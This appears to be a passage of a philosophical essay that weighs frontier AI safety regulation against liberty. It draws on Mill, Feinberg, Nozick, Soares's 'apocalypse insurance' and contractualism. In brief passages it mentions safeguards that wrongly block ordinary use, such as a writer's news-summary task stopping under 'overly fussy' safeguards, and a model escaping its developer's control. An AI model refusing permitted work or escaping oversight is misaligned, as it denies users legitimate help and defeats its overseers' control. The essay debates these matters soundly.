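In the fifth chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill wrote that only damage to others' interests, or the "probability of damage", can justify interference, so he meant the harm principle to cover risk. He added that damage does not always justify interference. Someone who wins a competitive examination causes the other candidates to lose, but society steps in only if the winner used fraud, treachery or force. By the same reasoning, the state is not justified in stopping an AI company merely because its better product takes a rival's customers.

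Mill called trade "a social act" because selling goods to the public affects other people's interests, which gives society jurisdiction over the sale. He supported free trade because he thought it produced cheaper and better goods, but he kept this argument separate from the principle of liberty. He therefore had no objection in principle to laws against adulterated food or laws that make employers protect workers in dangerous jobs. He took the same view of restrictions on "production for purposes of trade", which would include training a model to sell access to it. Mill thought all restraint is bad in itself, but under his argument a developer who objected to a safety test would have to show that the test doesn't work or costs too much.

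Mill was more critical of laws that make a product difficult or impossible to get, such as Maine's ban on alcohol, the ban on importing opium into China, and restrictions on the sale of poisons. He thought such laws infringe the liberty of the buyer, not the seller. By his reasoning, a duty to write a safety framework takes nothing from a model's users, but an order that removes a model from the market, like the one in June 2026, raises a question of liberty, mainly for the customers.

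### The sale of poisons

Mill accepted that governments should take precautions against crime. But he considered this preventive function "far more liable to be abused" than the power to punish, because someone can describe almost any legitimate activity as making some crime easier. He added that the description may be fair, so an official can abuse the power without lying. General-purpose AI is especially exposed to this argument, because a model that explains chemistry helps poisoners as well as students, and one that writes fluent emails also helps swindlers.

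Mill used the sale of poisons as a test case. If people bought poisons only to commit murder, he argued, the state could rightly ban them. But poisons also have innocent and useful purposes, and the state cannot restrict murderers' purchases without restricting everyone else's. Mill therefore compared several ways of making murder by poison harder.

Mill argued that the state may force a seller to label a drug as dangerous because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that it is poisonous. The AI equivalent is disclosure, such as New York's published risk summaries. But a label protects the person who reads it, and patients in a hospital shut down by an AI-assisted cyberattack will probably not have read the developer's summary. Disclosure protects them only if regulators, journalists or customers act on it. And while a chemist who sells arsenic knows it is poisonous, a developer may not know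 what its model can do until someone tests it, so requiring disclosure achieves little without also requiring testing.

Mill borrowed from Jeremy Bentham the term "preappointed evidence" for evidence that people must create in advance in case of a dispute, such as the signatures and witnesses on a contract. The law could require a seller of poison to record in a register the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the quality and quantity sold, and the buyer's stated purpose. If the buyer had no prescription, the law could also require a witness. Mill thought these rules would hardly inconvenience honest buyers but would make it much harder to misuse the poison without detection.

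Customer checks and usage logs are the closest AI counterpart to Mill's poison register. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, suggests that regulators could require developers to monitor misuse, which might involve people or AI systems reviewing usage logs, and to keep the logs for an appropriate time. But a log of conversations reveals much more than a poison register. It may contain a user's medical worries or religious doubts, so a government that could read it freely would threaten freedom of thought. A rule closer to Mill's would record who has access to a dangerous capability and why, but would not record ordinary conversations.

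A register also deters only people who fear getting caught. It does little to stop an attacker who is beyond the reach of the police or expects to die, and nothing to stop a model that escapes its developer's control. If the developer has published the model's weights, no seller is left to keep a register. Mill could accept that a register would sometimes only help the police find a murderer after the first death, but a pandemic could kill many people before the police found whoever started it.

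Incident reporting also creates evidence, but about the developer, and only after something has gone wrong. It is like requiring a chemist to tell the police when arsenic is stolen from the shop. It does not stop customers from buying anything, and nothing in Mill's chapter is a reason to oppose it.

Mill objected to requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase of poison, because this would make it "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to obtain for legitimate uses. The equivalent for AI would be requiring every user to get a professional's approval before using a capable model. Compute licensing is different because only the developer has to apply for permission, not its customers. Mill's objection would apply only if licensing were so slow or costly that customers could not get useful models.

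Mill thought the state should license only people known or vouched for as respectable to sell alcohol for drinking on the premises, and should withdraw a landlord's licence if he knowingly allowed, or could not prevent, repeated breaches of the peace. But he opposed limiting the number of pubs to make drink harder to get, because he thought this treated working people as children. His reasoning supports a licence that depends on whether a developer can protect its weights and control dangerous capabilities, but not one meant to keep powerful AI scarce because some adults would use it badly. The comparison with pubs is imperfect, because an AI regulator would have to assess a new and poorly understood product as well as the seller's character.

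Mill would let an officer pull a man back from a bridge known to be unsafe if there were no time to warn him. If the bridge only might be dangerous, Mill thought the officer should warn the man and let him decide, because nobody else can judge whether crossing is worth the risk to him. This reason does not apply to an AI developer whose work puts strangers at risk, so the example does not limit the state to issuing warnings about uncertain AI risks.

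### Rules that also bind careful developers

New York could fine a large developer for not publishing a safety framework, even if the company had trained a large, harmless model, taken every sensible precaution and endangered nobody. Whether the harm principle permits this depends on which version of the principle one accepts.

Duff and Marshall (2015), in *'Abstract Endangerment', Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, found two versions of the harm principle in the same paragraph of Mill. What they call the Harm Prevention Principle requires that the purpose of coercion be to prevent harm, while the Harmful Conduct Principle requires that the conduct the state deters itself tend to harm someone. They illustrate the difference with a driver who is over the legal alcohol limit but knows, perhaps from tests, that this amount does not impair her driving. She endangers nobody,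 so the Harmful Conduct Principle gives no reason to punish her. The Harm Prevention Principle does, if a fixed limit prevents more deaths than a law against driving while provably impaired.

Duff and Marshall defend a fixed alcohol limit for drivers by arguing that gentler measures would fail. If the state merely urged people to drive safely, careless drivers would ignore it and careful ones would not know how much they could drink. A recommended limit would not work either, because drivers tend to overestimate their skill. The state therefore needs firm rules and paperwork that lets it check whether people are following them. Exempting experts would not remove the burden, because they would have to take a test to prove their expertise. Duff and Marshall argue that once a rule is legitimate, citizens do wrong by breaking it even if they put nobody at risk, although the rule must be effective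 and must not burden people unreasonably.

This is a good defence of requiring safety frameworks and tests from companies that believe they don't need them. A developer may overestimate its precautions as easily as a driver overestimates her skill, and it also has money to gain from an early launch. But such rules inevitably burden some safe developers. *Risks, Rights, Statistics and Compulsory Measures* (Meyerson, 2009) discusses the same problem for preventive coercion in general, which relies on probabilities and so can restrict "false positives", people who were never dangerous. A company that loses two weeks to an unnecessary test has a much weaker complaint than a person whom the state locks up by mistake. If a regulator kept a harmless model off the market for years, the complaint would be more serious, especially from people who would have used it.

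The harm principle could also permit too much if it covers conduct that merely risks harm. Husak, in *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses* (1995), warned that it may then become empty. He pointed out that people who drop out of school may be more likely to commit crimes later, so the principle could support punishing them for dropping out. One remedy is to count only unreasonable risks. In *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales*, Feinberg calls a harm principle of this kind "virtually beyond controversy", at least as a statement of one good reason for a prohibition. But Husak noted that this remedy requires explaining which risks are unreasonable.

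### Feinberg's rules for weighing risk

In *Harm to Others*, the first volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, Feinberg (1984) gave legislators rules for weighing the gravity of a possible harm, its probability and the value of the conduct that might cause it. The graver the harm, the less probable it has to be before the state may prohibit the conduct, and the more probable it is, the less grave it has to be. Gravity and probability together determine the size of the risk, and a larger risk is less reasonable to run. But the more valuable the conduct is to the person who engages in it and to others, the more reasonable it is to accept the risk.

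These rules establish which considerations count for or against a restriction, but not how to weigh them against each other. Two hypothetical AI models, each worth $500 million a year to its users, illustrate how much the rules can settle. The first, Quill, writes business letters, and fraudsters will almost certainly use it to steal about $5 million a year. The second, Vector, helps with scientific work. There is a 1 in 10,000 chance that within a year someone will use its knowledge of biology to start an epidemic that kills a million people.

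Fraud committed with Quill is likely but does little harm, and users would lose a hundred times as much from a ban as the victims lose from the fraud. The fraud is still unacceptable. The developer could close accounts that send thousands of identical letters, and the state may reasonably require this if it is cheap and effective.

Vector has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a million deaths, so its expected toll is 100 deaths a year. The state can reduce that risk without banning the model, so what it should put on Feinberg's scale is the value of what the rule takes away, which is usually much less than the value of the whole model. Suppose that a two-week test would lead the developer to remove some dangerous knowledge that few customers need, and that this would halve the risk. The delay would cost users about $19 million and prevent 50 expected deaths in the first year, at less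 than $400,000 each, which few people would call unreasonable.

The result depends heavily on the probability of an epidemic. If that probability were one in a billion, the same test would cost about $38 billion for each expected death it prevented, and Feinberg's rules would count against it. A later section considers what a legislature should do when nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth.

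Judge Learned Hand used this kind of reasoning in *Dennis v. United States*, the prosecution of Communist Party leaders, when he asked whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justified limiting speech. Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia of the First Amendment notes that under this formula even a small probability could justify suppression if the supposed harm were grave enough. Someone could therefore defend almost any restriction by inventing a terrible enough disaster.

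Feinberg's harm principle includes a partial safeguard. As Duff and Marshall quote it, preventing harm is a good reason for a criminal law only if no other means would be equally effective "at no greater cost to other values". A possible epidemic cannot justify banning Vector if a test would protect people just as well. But if the danger were real and only a ban would work, the principle could support one.

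### Activities that are harmless in most hands

Most people who use a capable model harm nobody, but a few may do great damage. Feinberg discussed activities of this sort under the heading of "aggregative harms". The state can ban such an activity, permit it for everyone, or license only some people to engage in it. Licensing, the apparent compromise, works only if officials can tell dangerous people from safe ones without imposing too great a burden.

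It is difficult to stop dangerous people without also restricting many innocent ones when dangerous people are rare. Suppose a model has ten million users, a hundred of whom intend serious harm. A check that correctly refuses 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly refuses 1% of the others would turn away 90 dangerous users and about 100,000 innocent ones. Now suppose the check applies only to advanced help with designing viruses, and 5,000 people want this help, including the same hundred dangerous users. The check would still stop 90 of them but would wrongly refuse only about 49 people. Requiring a licence for a narrow and dangerous capability can therefore be reasonable even when requiring one for any use of AI would not be.

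A restriction on what a model can do may reduce legitimate use more than misuse, a problem Anderljung and Hazell (2023) call the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*. They consider such restrictions warranted when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to intervene. Restricting Quill because it makes fraud easier might fail this test, since police and banks can already do much to prevent fraud. Restricting Vector's dangerous biology capabilities seems to pass.

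The uses lost to safeguards are often mundane. Loukides, a technology writer at O'Reilly, had used an Anthropic model every day for a couple of months to read roughly a dozen news sites and summarise the most important articles. Then it suddenly stopped working, and he blamed "overly fussy" new safeguards. His complaint alone does not show that the safeguards were wrong. But a safeguard that goes wrong for many customers can do a great deal of harm in total, and a regulator that hears only about the attacks it prevented will tend to underestimate that harm.

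Feinberg recommended licensing most clearly for pollution, where one factory does little damage but many together do a lot. Husak quotes Feinberg's preference for an agency "empowered to grant, withhold, and suspend licenses". AI spam may be similar, since no single model floods people's inboxes, but an engineered epidemic is different because one model and one user could be enough to cause it.

### When a later user does the harm

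The developer can object that someone else will decide to defraud a pensioner or release a virus. People do not normally hold the maker of a kitchen knife responsible for a stabbing. If the harm principle is about a person's own conduct, it is not obvious why another person's choice should limit what a developer may sell.

Duff and Marshall consider someone who leaves a gun and ammunition in his car, where a thief might find them. On one view, he is answerable for a later shooting only if he was involved in some further way, for instance by leaving the gun there to help the thief. On another, citizens have a responsibility to avoid making some serious crimes too easy. The scope of this responsibility is hard to define, and a law requiring only "reasonable care" would give people little guidance. Duff and Marshall see this as a reason for specific rules about who may own a gun and how they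 must store it.

The legislature can therefore require a supplier to take precautions without deciding that the supplier is partly to blame for any harm. For example, it may require a developer to protect its model weights from theft even if the thief alone would be to blame for an attack. Whether the developer is also responsible for the attack matters more for punishment, and for compensation, which the next section discusses.

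Husak contrasts someone who runs a school for bank robbers with someone who owns burglar's tools. He thinks the state may punish both, though neither has yet violated anyone's rights. A general-purpose model is more like a hardware shop than a school for robbers, because most customers come for innocent reasons. But a developer often knows more than a shopkeeper. If it finds in testing that a model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, it can foresee a specific crime. The developer is also more answerable if the criminal would have struggled to get the same help elsewhere and if the developer could easily have removed the danger.

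A developer's responsibility for misuse also depends on how much control it has over the model. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can continue to guard against misuse by refusing requests or closing accounts. It loses this control if it publishes the weights, so most of its responsibility then depends on what it knew when it published them.

The later user of an AI system may also be a government. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) examined Lavender, an Israeli military targeting system, and the automated number-plate readers made by the American company Flock Safety. It found that users could neglect or easily bypass safeguards that relied on them to follow procedures. It advises developers to assume that governments may repurpose their systems, and to build in technical protections. This is a reason to make suppliers take precautions against misuse by others, and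 also a reason not to let officials exempt their own agencies from them.

### How much misuse should a free society accept?

The philosopher Kevin Mills (2024), in *Technology, liberty, and guardrails*, argues that developers should not have unlimited authority to decide how people use their products. He uses "guardrail" to mean a restriction on what a technology can do that prevents people from misusing it. He accepts guardrails only if they prevent accidental misuse or are a proportionate way to stop people from using the technology to violate others' rights. Such guardrails can even be morally obligatory. But he thinks it is sometimes acceptable for developers to release technologies that people will inevitably misuse, because some misuse is "one of the costs of liberty".

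Preventing accidents respects the user's will, much as pulling a man back from John Stuart Mill's broken bridge respects his, since the user does not want the accident. A guardrail that protects other people's rights does override what the user wants, which is presumably why Mills requires it to be proportionate. Tang Institute's *Moral Guardrails in ChatGPT* describes a talk Mills gave in 2023, whose examples included ChatGPT's refusals to help make an explosive device and to write a story in which the Covid vaccine causes major health problems. His later test easily justifies the first refusal. It is harder to see whose rights the story would violate, at least if nobody presents it as fact.

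Mills was writing about companies that restrict their users, but users lose the same option when the state orders the restriction. If it would be wrong for a developer to block a legitimate use, a law requiring every developer to block it needs at least as good a justification, and arguably a better one. A customer who dislikes one company's guardrails may find another company, but she cannot escape a law that applies to all of them. But a legislature answers to voters and can set the same rules for everyone, while a company answers mainly to its owners. The state therefore has a better claim than a company to decide which risks the public must bear, but not to decide which lawful opinions or stories a model may help people write.

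Mills's defence of users' freedom does not apply to much of frontier regulation. A rule that requires a company to secure its model weights or report a loss of control governs how the company runs its own business and does not stop customers from doing anything. The argument bears more directly on rules that make a developer refuse certain requests, check its customers' identities or keep a model off the market until it has installed guardrails.

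Catastrophic misuse fits his second ground, since someone who starts an epidemic violates the rights of everyone it kills. His remark about the downsides of liberty should not reassure anyone about such misuse. A society can tolerate some fraud because courts can punish the fraudsters and victims can often recover, but it cannot undo a million deaths, and the victims would have died because other people exercised a liberty. So the argument permits strict guardrails against such attacks, and probably laws that require them.

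Proportionality still limits what those laws may contain. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) similarly argues that when websites block AI agents acting for users, the restrictions should respond to concrete risks and target specific unlawful conduct, partly so that platforms cannot use them to keep out competitors. A government could also misuse a safety rule to protect a favoured company or silence a critic. Mill's warning about preventive power applies here, because an official could truthfully say that the restricted model might have helped a criminal.

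## Do individual rights forbid imposing AI risks on others?

Feinberg's rules require weighing a possible harm against the value of the conduct that might cause it, so a large enough benefit to a model's customers could justify a risk to strangers who gain nothing. Natural-rights libertarians reject this weighing. They hold that people have rights over their own bodies and property which nobody may violate, however much others would gain, and that the state may do little beyond enforcing those rights. This view is usually used to argue against regulation, but it also limits what an AI developer may do, because strangers have a right not to be killed.

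A right not to be killed clearly forbids shooting someone, but it is less clear whether it forbids an act with one chance in a million of killing someone. If every such risk violates the right, nobody may drive, because any trip might kill a pedestrian. If only an actual death violates it, a company may risk everyone's life and does no wrong unless someone dies, and by then there may be no survivors to object. *Absolutist AI* (2023) describes the same dilemma for any theory that makes the duty not to kill absolute, including one that engineers might build into an AI system.

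One solution is to ignore risks below some threshold and forbid the rest. *Absolutist AI* objects that this treats a small risk of killing one person the same as an equal risk of killing a billion. The threshold also has strange implications when every option exceeds it, because the agent must then take the smallest risk, however much more good a slightly larger one would do.

Barbara Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, thinks the problem affects nearly everything people do. Some philosophers have tried to explain the duty not to harm others without adding up gains and losses across people. She concludes that many of their principles do add them up, though not openly, and that the others work only for a few unusual cases. Applied to the everyday conduct that causes almost all accidental harm, these principles "would rule out all action". Her *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist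 Approach to Torts* (2015) adds that a ban on harming others cannot separate good risks from bad ones. For example, two drivers may behave identically, and no one can tell in advance which of them will hit a child.

### Why paying afterwards may not be enough

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the best-known libertarian attempt to solve this problem. In the fourth chapter, Nozick imagines people without a government who hire private agencies to protect them. He asks whether an agency may stop an outsider from punishing its clients if the outsider decides guilt by an unreliable method, such as reading tea leaves. To answer, he needs a general account of when people may prohibit conduct that only might violate someone's rights.

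Nozick pictured a person's rights as a boundary that others need consent to cross. He then asked why a society should ever forbid a crossing if the person who crosses fully compensates the victim, leaving them no worse off than without the crossing.

One reason is that some people would get away without paying. Suppose *p* is the chance of catching the person and *G* is what he gains if he escapes. If he is caught, he pays compensation (*C*), suffers the ordeal of arrest and trial (*D*) and covers the cost of the investigation (*E*). The prospect of paying will probably not deter him if

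*p* × (*C* + *D* + *E*) < (1 − *p*) × *G*.

If a developer saves $10 million by skipping a security measure and has a 10% chance of getting caught, the net loss from getting caught must reach $90 million to cancel the expected gain. Investigators may find it hard to trace a cyberattack to the model that helped plan it, so a duty to pay for harm afterwards could leave careless developers with a profit.

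Full compensation also divides the gains unfairly. Suppose a company would pay up to $1,000 for the right to do something to you, and you would accept as little as $100. A negotiation might settle on any price in between. If the company may act without negotiating and pay full compensation, the price is always $100 and the company keeps the whole $900 gain.

The argument Nozick found most interesting concerns fear. A man might hear that someone slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000, and think the money was worth the injury. But if a stranger told him "I may break your arm in the next month" and promised the same sum in compensation, he would spend the month jumping at noises. The attacker could compensate the people he attacked, but nobody would compensate the others who had been afraid. Nozick concluded that the public has an interest in prohibiting acts that people fear even when they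 know they will be fully compensated. Temporarily taking someone's car is not such an act, since few people would be afraid of it.

Fear is an unreliable guide to AI risk, because people do not fear dangers they have not heard of, and millions may fear a harmless product. Nozick himself suspected that people who grew up among random dangers might learn to tolerate them, in which case his explanation based on fear would not be very deep. He also gave two reasons that do not depend on anyone's state of mind: money cannot compensate for some injuries, and the person who causes an injury may be unable to pay. These reasons fit frontier AI better. If a model helped someone start an epidemic that killed a million people, the dead could not be compensated, and paying each of their families even $1 million would cost $1 trillion.

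### The missing threshold

Nozick would allow some actions that cross a person's moral boundaries without their consent. Punishing people for accidents would make everyone's life insecure, and people often can't ask permission because they don't know who the victim will be. A complete ban would also end useful activities such as mining and running trains. He pointed out that a train may endanger a passer-by as much as forcing them to play Russian roulette with a gun that has enough chambers. People allow the train and forbid the game because the train is more valuable.

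Nozick thought it difficult even to imagine a principled way for the natural-rights tradition to decide how large a risk must be before it violates a right. One option is to multiply the probability of a harm by its severity and forbid anything above a fixed value. But the tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so that value could be no higher than a penny. If a life is worth $1 million, one chance in 100 million of death is already a penny's worth of harm, and an airport probably imposes a greater risk than that on some of its neighbours.

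Without a threshold, a society can still ban a risky act, allow it if the person pays those who actually get hurt, or allow it if the person pays everyone put at risk. Nozick thought that paying everyone would be fairest, but that measuring every risk and making every payment would cost far too much. He discussed a cheaper idea from the legal philosopher Charles Fried, in which people let each other impose normal risks of death because each of them gains the same freedom. Nozick considered this workable but somewhat unfair, since a child killed by a car, for instance, never had the benefit of driving one.

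### What does the state owe a developer it refuses?

Bans can be unfair too. A person with epilepsy might drive all his life without hurting anyone, but officials cannot know this in advance, and losing the right to drive is a serious disadvantage where everyone depends on cars. Nozick argued that people who forbid such a person to drive for their own safety must compensate him, perhaps by paying for taxis, and called this the principle of compensation. The principle also discourages needless bans, because people will not be willing to pay for a ban that benefits them less than it harms those it restricts.

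A regulator might refuse a company a licence to train a model because the company cannot show that the model would be safe. Nozick's nearest example is a manufacturer who wants to use an efficient but very risky process. Nozick thought that if the process were banned, the factory's neighbours would owe the manufacturer nothing for his lost profits. The manufacturer would be worse off than he would have been without the ban, but not disadvantaged compared with other people, who also have to earn their living safely. An AI company that can still sell its earlier models is in much the same position.

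The company also could not demand as much as the public would pay to be rid of the danger. Nozick compared such a payment to blackmail, because the people who pay end up no better off than if the company had never existed.

The company might reply that it is only earning a living, as nearly everyone does. Nozick admitted that almost any activity looks normal under some description, which made his principle hard to apply. He also thought that a person with no other way to earn a living perhaps deserved compensation. A start-up with a single product could try to claim this exception, but its engineers can usually find other work and its investors can put their money elsewhere.

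Some customers have a better claim to compensation than the developer. The hypothetical check on virus-design help in the previous section refused about 49 innocent people because officials could not distinguish them from the dangerous ones. Those innocent people are in a similar position to the driver with epilepsy. The principle suggests that the state could still refuse a biologist unsupervised access to the model, but if the refusal kept her from doing her ordinary work, the public should compensate her, for example by paying for supervised access.

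### The libertarian case against Nozick

Many libertarians thought Nozick had conceded too much to the state. Jared Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, defends an objection from the economist Murray Rothbard, who believed markets could supply all the protection people needed. Rothbard warned that once people may use force against an activity because it is risky, "the sky is the limit". Warren adds that Nozick also permits coercion when nobody knows how large the risk is. The size of the risk from a new AI model is often unknown, so the objection applies directly to safety rules.

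Warren would rely on the right of self-defence instead. You may stop an armed robber who is entering your home, even though his gun might be unloaded, because he has begun an attack. Nobody may use force against a group of known robbers just for meeting over pizza, since they have only made a robbery more likely. By this test, a company that trains a model seems closer to the robbers meeting over pizza, because it has not begun to attack anyone. But Warren concedes in a footnote that his test does not obviously justify laws against drunk driving or dangerous science experiments. Frontier training is much like a dangerous experiment, so the test fails in the kind of case where people most need one.

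Some natural-rights theorists also make an exception for imminent catastrophe. In Warren's example, Professor Evil has built a machine that destroys reality at the press of a button. Nozick declined to say whether rights can be overridden in such cases. Such an exception would let the state shut down a model that was about to cause a disaster, but it would not justify routine testing, which takes place before anyone knows whether a disaster is coming.

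Critics also attacked the idea of compensation. The legal theorist Randy Barnett, whom Warren quotes, argued that compensation is what a wrongdoer owes afterwards, and that only consent makes a boundary crossing permissible. Robert Paul Wolff, a left-wing anarchist, thought that Nozick's strong theory of rights committed him to the same strict conclusion. Wolff called that conclusion crazy, because it would immobilise everyone, and saw compensation as Nozick's compromise to avoid it. Joshua Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, also thought Nozick's treatment of risk radically mistaken, but he blamed the method of deriving the principles of a just state from an imagined life without one. Nozick's text gives this some support. He wrote that somebody has to decide which risky activities are valuable enough to continue, and that people without a government have no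 one entitled to do so. In a country with a legislature, the legislature is entitled to decide, though it may decide badly.

### Paying in advance for the end of the world

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with extinction risk from AI, argues that libertarians can oppose reckless AI development without giving up their principles. If a neighbour's factory fills the air with lead dust, most libertarians would agree he should pay for the damage. If he risks causing damage he could never pay for, he keeps the profits when things go well and leaves others with the losses when they do not. Soares regards this as a form of theft.

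Liability insurance normally covers losses larger than a company could afford to pay for itself. Suppose each of a hundred companies has a 1% chance of causing a loss ten times as large as everything it owns. On average one of them will cause such a loss, and together they can cover it if each contributes a tenth of its wealth. But an insurer would sell cover against human extinction for almost nothing, because nobody would survive to make a claim. Soares therefore proposes "apocalypse insurance", which the developer pays in advance to every person it puts at risk. "Insurance" is a loose name for this, because a payment made before any loss is a price for taking the risk.

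This is Nozick's policy of paying everyone who faces the risk. He also suggested a cheaper alternative, in which society could compensate the estates of people killed by a risky activity. A person could benefit while still alive by selling the right to that payment to a company. Extinction rules out this alternative because no estates or companies would be left to collect the payment.

An example shows how large the payments could be. Suppose training a model has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, and people would accept $1,000 to run a one-in-a-thousand risk of death. Economists would say that these people value a "statistical life" at $1 million, because a thousand of them would together receive $1 million and on average one of them would die. With 8.2 billion people in the world, the developer would owe

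8.2 billion × 0.001 × $1 million = $8.2 trillion.

If the chance were one in a million, each person would receive $1 and the total would be $8.2 billion. A large AI company might be able to raise that much, but none could pay the $8.2 trillion owed for a 0.1% risk. Having to pay compensation would also give developers a reason to reduce the risk, since halving it from 0.1% would save them $4.1 trillion, far more than any safety test costs.

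Soares intends the scheme to show that a company which cannot pay for a risk to other people has no right to take it. He does not expect any government to adopt the scheme and doubts that existing institutions could run it. He favours an internationally coordinated shutdown of advanced AI development, enforced by states, as a last resort.

### Objections to the price

The most obvious objection to Soares's scheme is that nobody agrees on how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Car insurers can study millions of accidents, but there are no past human extinctions to study. One critic used a forecast that AI had a 0.38% chance of causing an apocalypse before 2100, valued the world at twenty years of economic output, and calculated a bill of about $100 billion a year. By the same method, anyone whose work had more than one chance in 25 million of destroying the world would owe at least $1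 million a year, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure so small a chance. Soares suggests letting prediction markets estimate the risk, but a trader who correctly bet on extinction could never collect the winnings.

Other critics pointed out that some people would refuse any price. Somebody with few savings might accept a serious risk of death for $1 million, while somebody who is already rich might turn down any amount. The statistical-life figure also works only for small risks. A person who accepts $1,000 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of death would probably not accept $500,000 for a one-in-two chance. Since the same model endangers everybody, the developer cannot leave out the people who refuse. If each person has a veto, one refusal stops the project. If officials set a standard price and impose it on everyone, the payment no longer shows consent, and Barnett would say that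 it does not make imposing the risk permissible.

The scheme could also give officials too much power. A critic of Soares warned that anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom can invent an *externality*, a cost that falls on outsiders. For example, a religious official might charge gay couples for the risk that God will punish the city. A defender of the idea answered that this is a dispute about facts, which courts can settle. That answer works better for divine punishment than for AI, where well-informed people disagree about the facts. In *The Ethics of Liberty*, Rothbard allowed force only against threats that are "palpable, immediate, and direct". This limit would restrain officials, but it would also protect a developer whose mistake would cause harm without warning.

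A developer might offer benefits in place of money. Suppose a company plans to keep 10% of the wealth from a future superintelligence and share 90% with humanity. It could raise humanity's share to 91% and call the increase compensation for the risk. The increase might be worth more than $8.2 trillion on paper, although the company would have handed over nothing and made nobody safer. But refusing all such offers could block a project with a very small chance of disaster and an excellent chance of ending most diseases.

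A reasonable compromise might count only benefits that people already receive or could enforce in court. But receiving a real benefit does not prove consent. Nozick gives the example of people who throw books into your house and then demand payment. You may like the books, but you owe nothing because you never agreed to buy them.

### Could each person reasonably reject the risk?

Contractualism asks whether an act can be justified to others, rather than whether they actually consented to it. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon held that an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Richard Endörfer explains two further rules for what is reasonable in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (2025). Every objection must come from the standpoint of a single person, so minor complaints do not add up. And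 it is unreasonable to reject a principle if every alternative would burden someone else much more. It would therefore be wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people slight discomfort, because none of them has a complaint as serious as his.

With risks, the answer depends on when one compares the complaints. Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Over his lifetime, Jeb has a one-in-a-million chance of being seriously injured by a falling piece of aircraft, and ten million other people are in the same situation.

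*Ex ante* contractualists compare people's prospects beforehand. On this view Jeb's complaint is tiny, and the travellers' certain loss if nobody may fly outweighs it. *Ex post* contractualists consider what happens to whoever gets hurt. About ten people will be hurt, and if the accidents are independent, the chance that all ten million escape is only about 1 in 22,000. A terrible injury is a much weightier complaint than a cancelled holiday, so the *ex post* view seems to forbid flying.

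Most people find that conclusion absurd, but Endörfer argues that the *ex ante* view also has a serious fault. If Jeb loses an arm to falling debris, the view can justify compensating him only for the tiny risk he faced, which would be $1 for a $1 million injury. Endörfer calls this callous. He believes the *ex post* view can explain why Jeb should be compensated for the injury itself, and that it forbids less than its critics suppose.

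The two views differ much less over extinction. Aircraft debris is almost certain to hit somebody, but extinction kills either everyone or no one. If a model has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, there is a 99.9% chance that nobody dies this way. The harm is therefore not "foreseeable" in Endörfer's sense, which requires near certainty that at least one person will suffer it. When a harm is not foreseeable, even *ex post* contractualists may discount a complaint by its probability. Each person then has the same complaint on either view, a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, so the *ex post* view gives people no extra protection against extinction, even though it seemed too strict about aeroplanes.

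Whether that complaint is strong enough depends on how strongly others could object to the alternatives. Someone with a fatal illness that AI might cure has a serious objection to a permanent ban on advanced models, but a weaker one to a test that delays a model by two weeks, though even two weeks could matter for a few patients. Contractualism therefore supports effective, low-burden precautions more clearly than a ban.

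It also implies that 8.2 billion people at risk have no stronger case than one person who faces the same danger alone, which is very hard to believe. Barbara Fried doubts that we can avoid adding up claims across people, and her doubts seem well founded here, because the obvious reason to take more care with everyone's life than with one person's is that there are more people.

### How far AI resembles flying and driving

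In *Contractualism and risk imposition* (2008), James Lenman asks how it can be reasonable to accept a risk of harms that nobody may inflict directly. He found it difficult to say what "directly" means, because it is hard to justify treating intended harms differently from those a person merely foresees. An AI developer therefore cannot rely much on its lack of intent to hurt anyone. It needs to show that the risk is acceptable for some other reason, as the risks of cars and aeroplanes are.

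Consent does not distinguish AI from flying. Airline passengers consent to the danger by buying a ticket, and an AI company's customers do something similar when they accept its terms, but Jeb has not consented to flying, and people who never use AI have not consented to its risks. Nozick would not accept majority approval as a solution, because he denied that 51% or even 85% of people could acquire a right over the others by agreeing among themselves. AI raises a further difficulty because most of the people an American model might kill cannot vote in American elections.

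Charles Fried's arrangement suits driving well, since most adults both impose and face the risk of a crash. It does not suit frontier AI, because ordinary people cannot impose a comparable risk on OpenAI or Google. Many of them may still benefit from AI. A patient who has never used a computer may one day take a drug discovered with its help, much as Jeb may depend on medicine that arrives by air. But a village without internet access could face an engineered epidemic within months and receive the benefits late or not at all.

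Some risks are also easier to avoid than others. Anyone can refuse to fly, and one libertarian advises people who worry about falling aircraft to move house. Nobody can move away from a global pandemic. Driving is closer to the pandemic case, because pedestrians cannot really avoid cars either.

Commercial flying and AI differ more sharply over compensation. Endörfer quotes the philosopher Rahul Kumar, who thinks a principle that permits commercial flying should require airlines to take due care and should give anyone they injure a claim to compensation. If an AI model killed everyone, nobody could use that claim, so the requirement of due care would be the only protection left. It would need to be at least as strict as the rules for aviation, where aircraft must already be certified and pilots licensed.

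Most harm from AI falls far short of extinction. Pensioners who lose money to letters written by Quill, the business-letter model from the previous section, are still alive to sue, and many of them probably use similar models themselves. Someone who accepts cars under the rules of the road has little reason to reject Quill under comparable rules. But it may take a test to find out whether a new model is more like Quill or could help start an epidemic. Even a libertarian who objects only to models that dangerous therefore has a reason to want the test.

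## Can a restriction be justified as protecting liberty itself?

A libertarian can support testing a dangerous model because it might kill someone. Supporters of the protective justification go further and hold that the test serves liberty, so that even a person who ranks liberty above every other good has a reason to accept it. Their argument has five premises:

1. People who are dead, coerced or deprived of self-government cannot exercise their liberties.
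2. Some AI systems credibly threaten to do these things to people.
3. A particular safety rule would reduce the threat.
4. The freedom that the rule limits is less central than the freedoms it secures.
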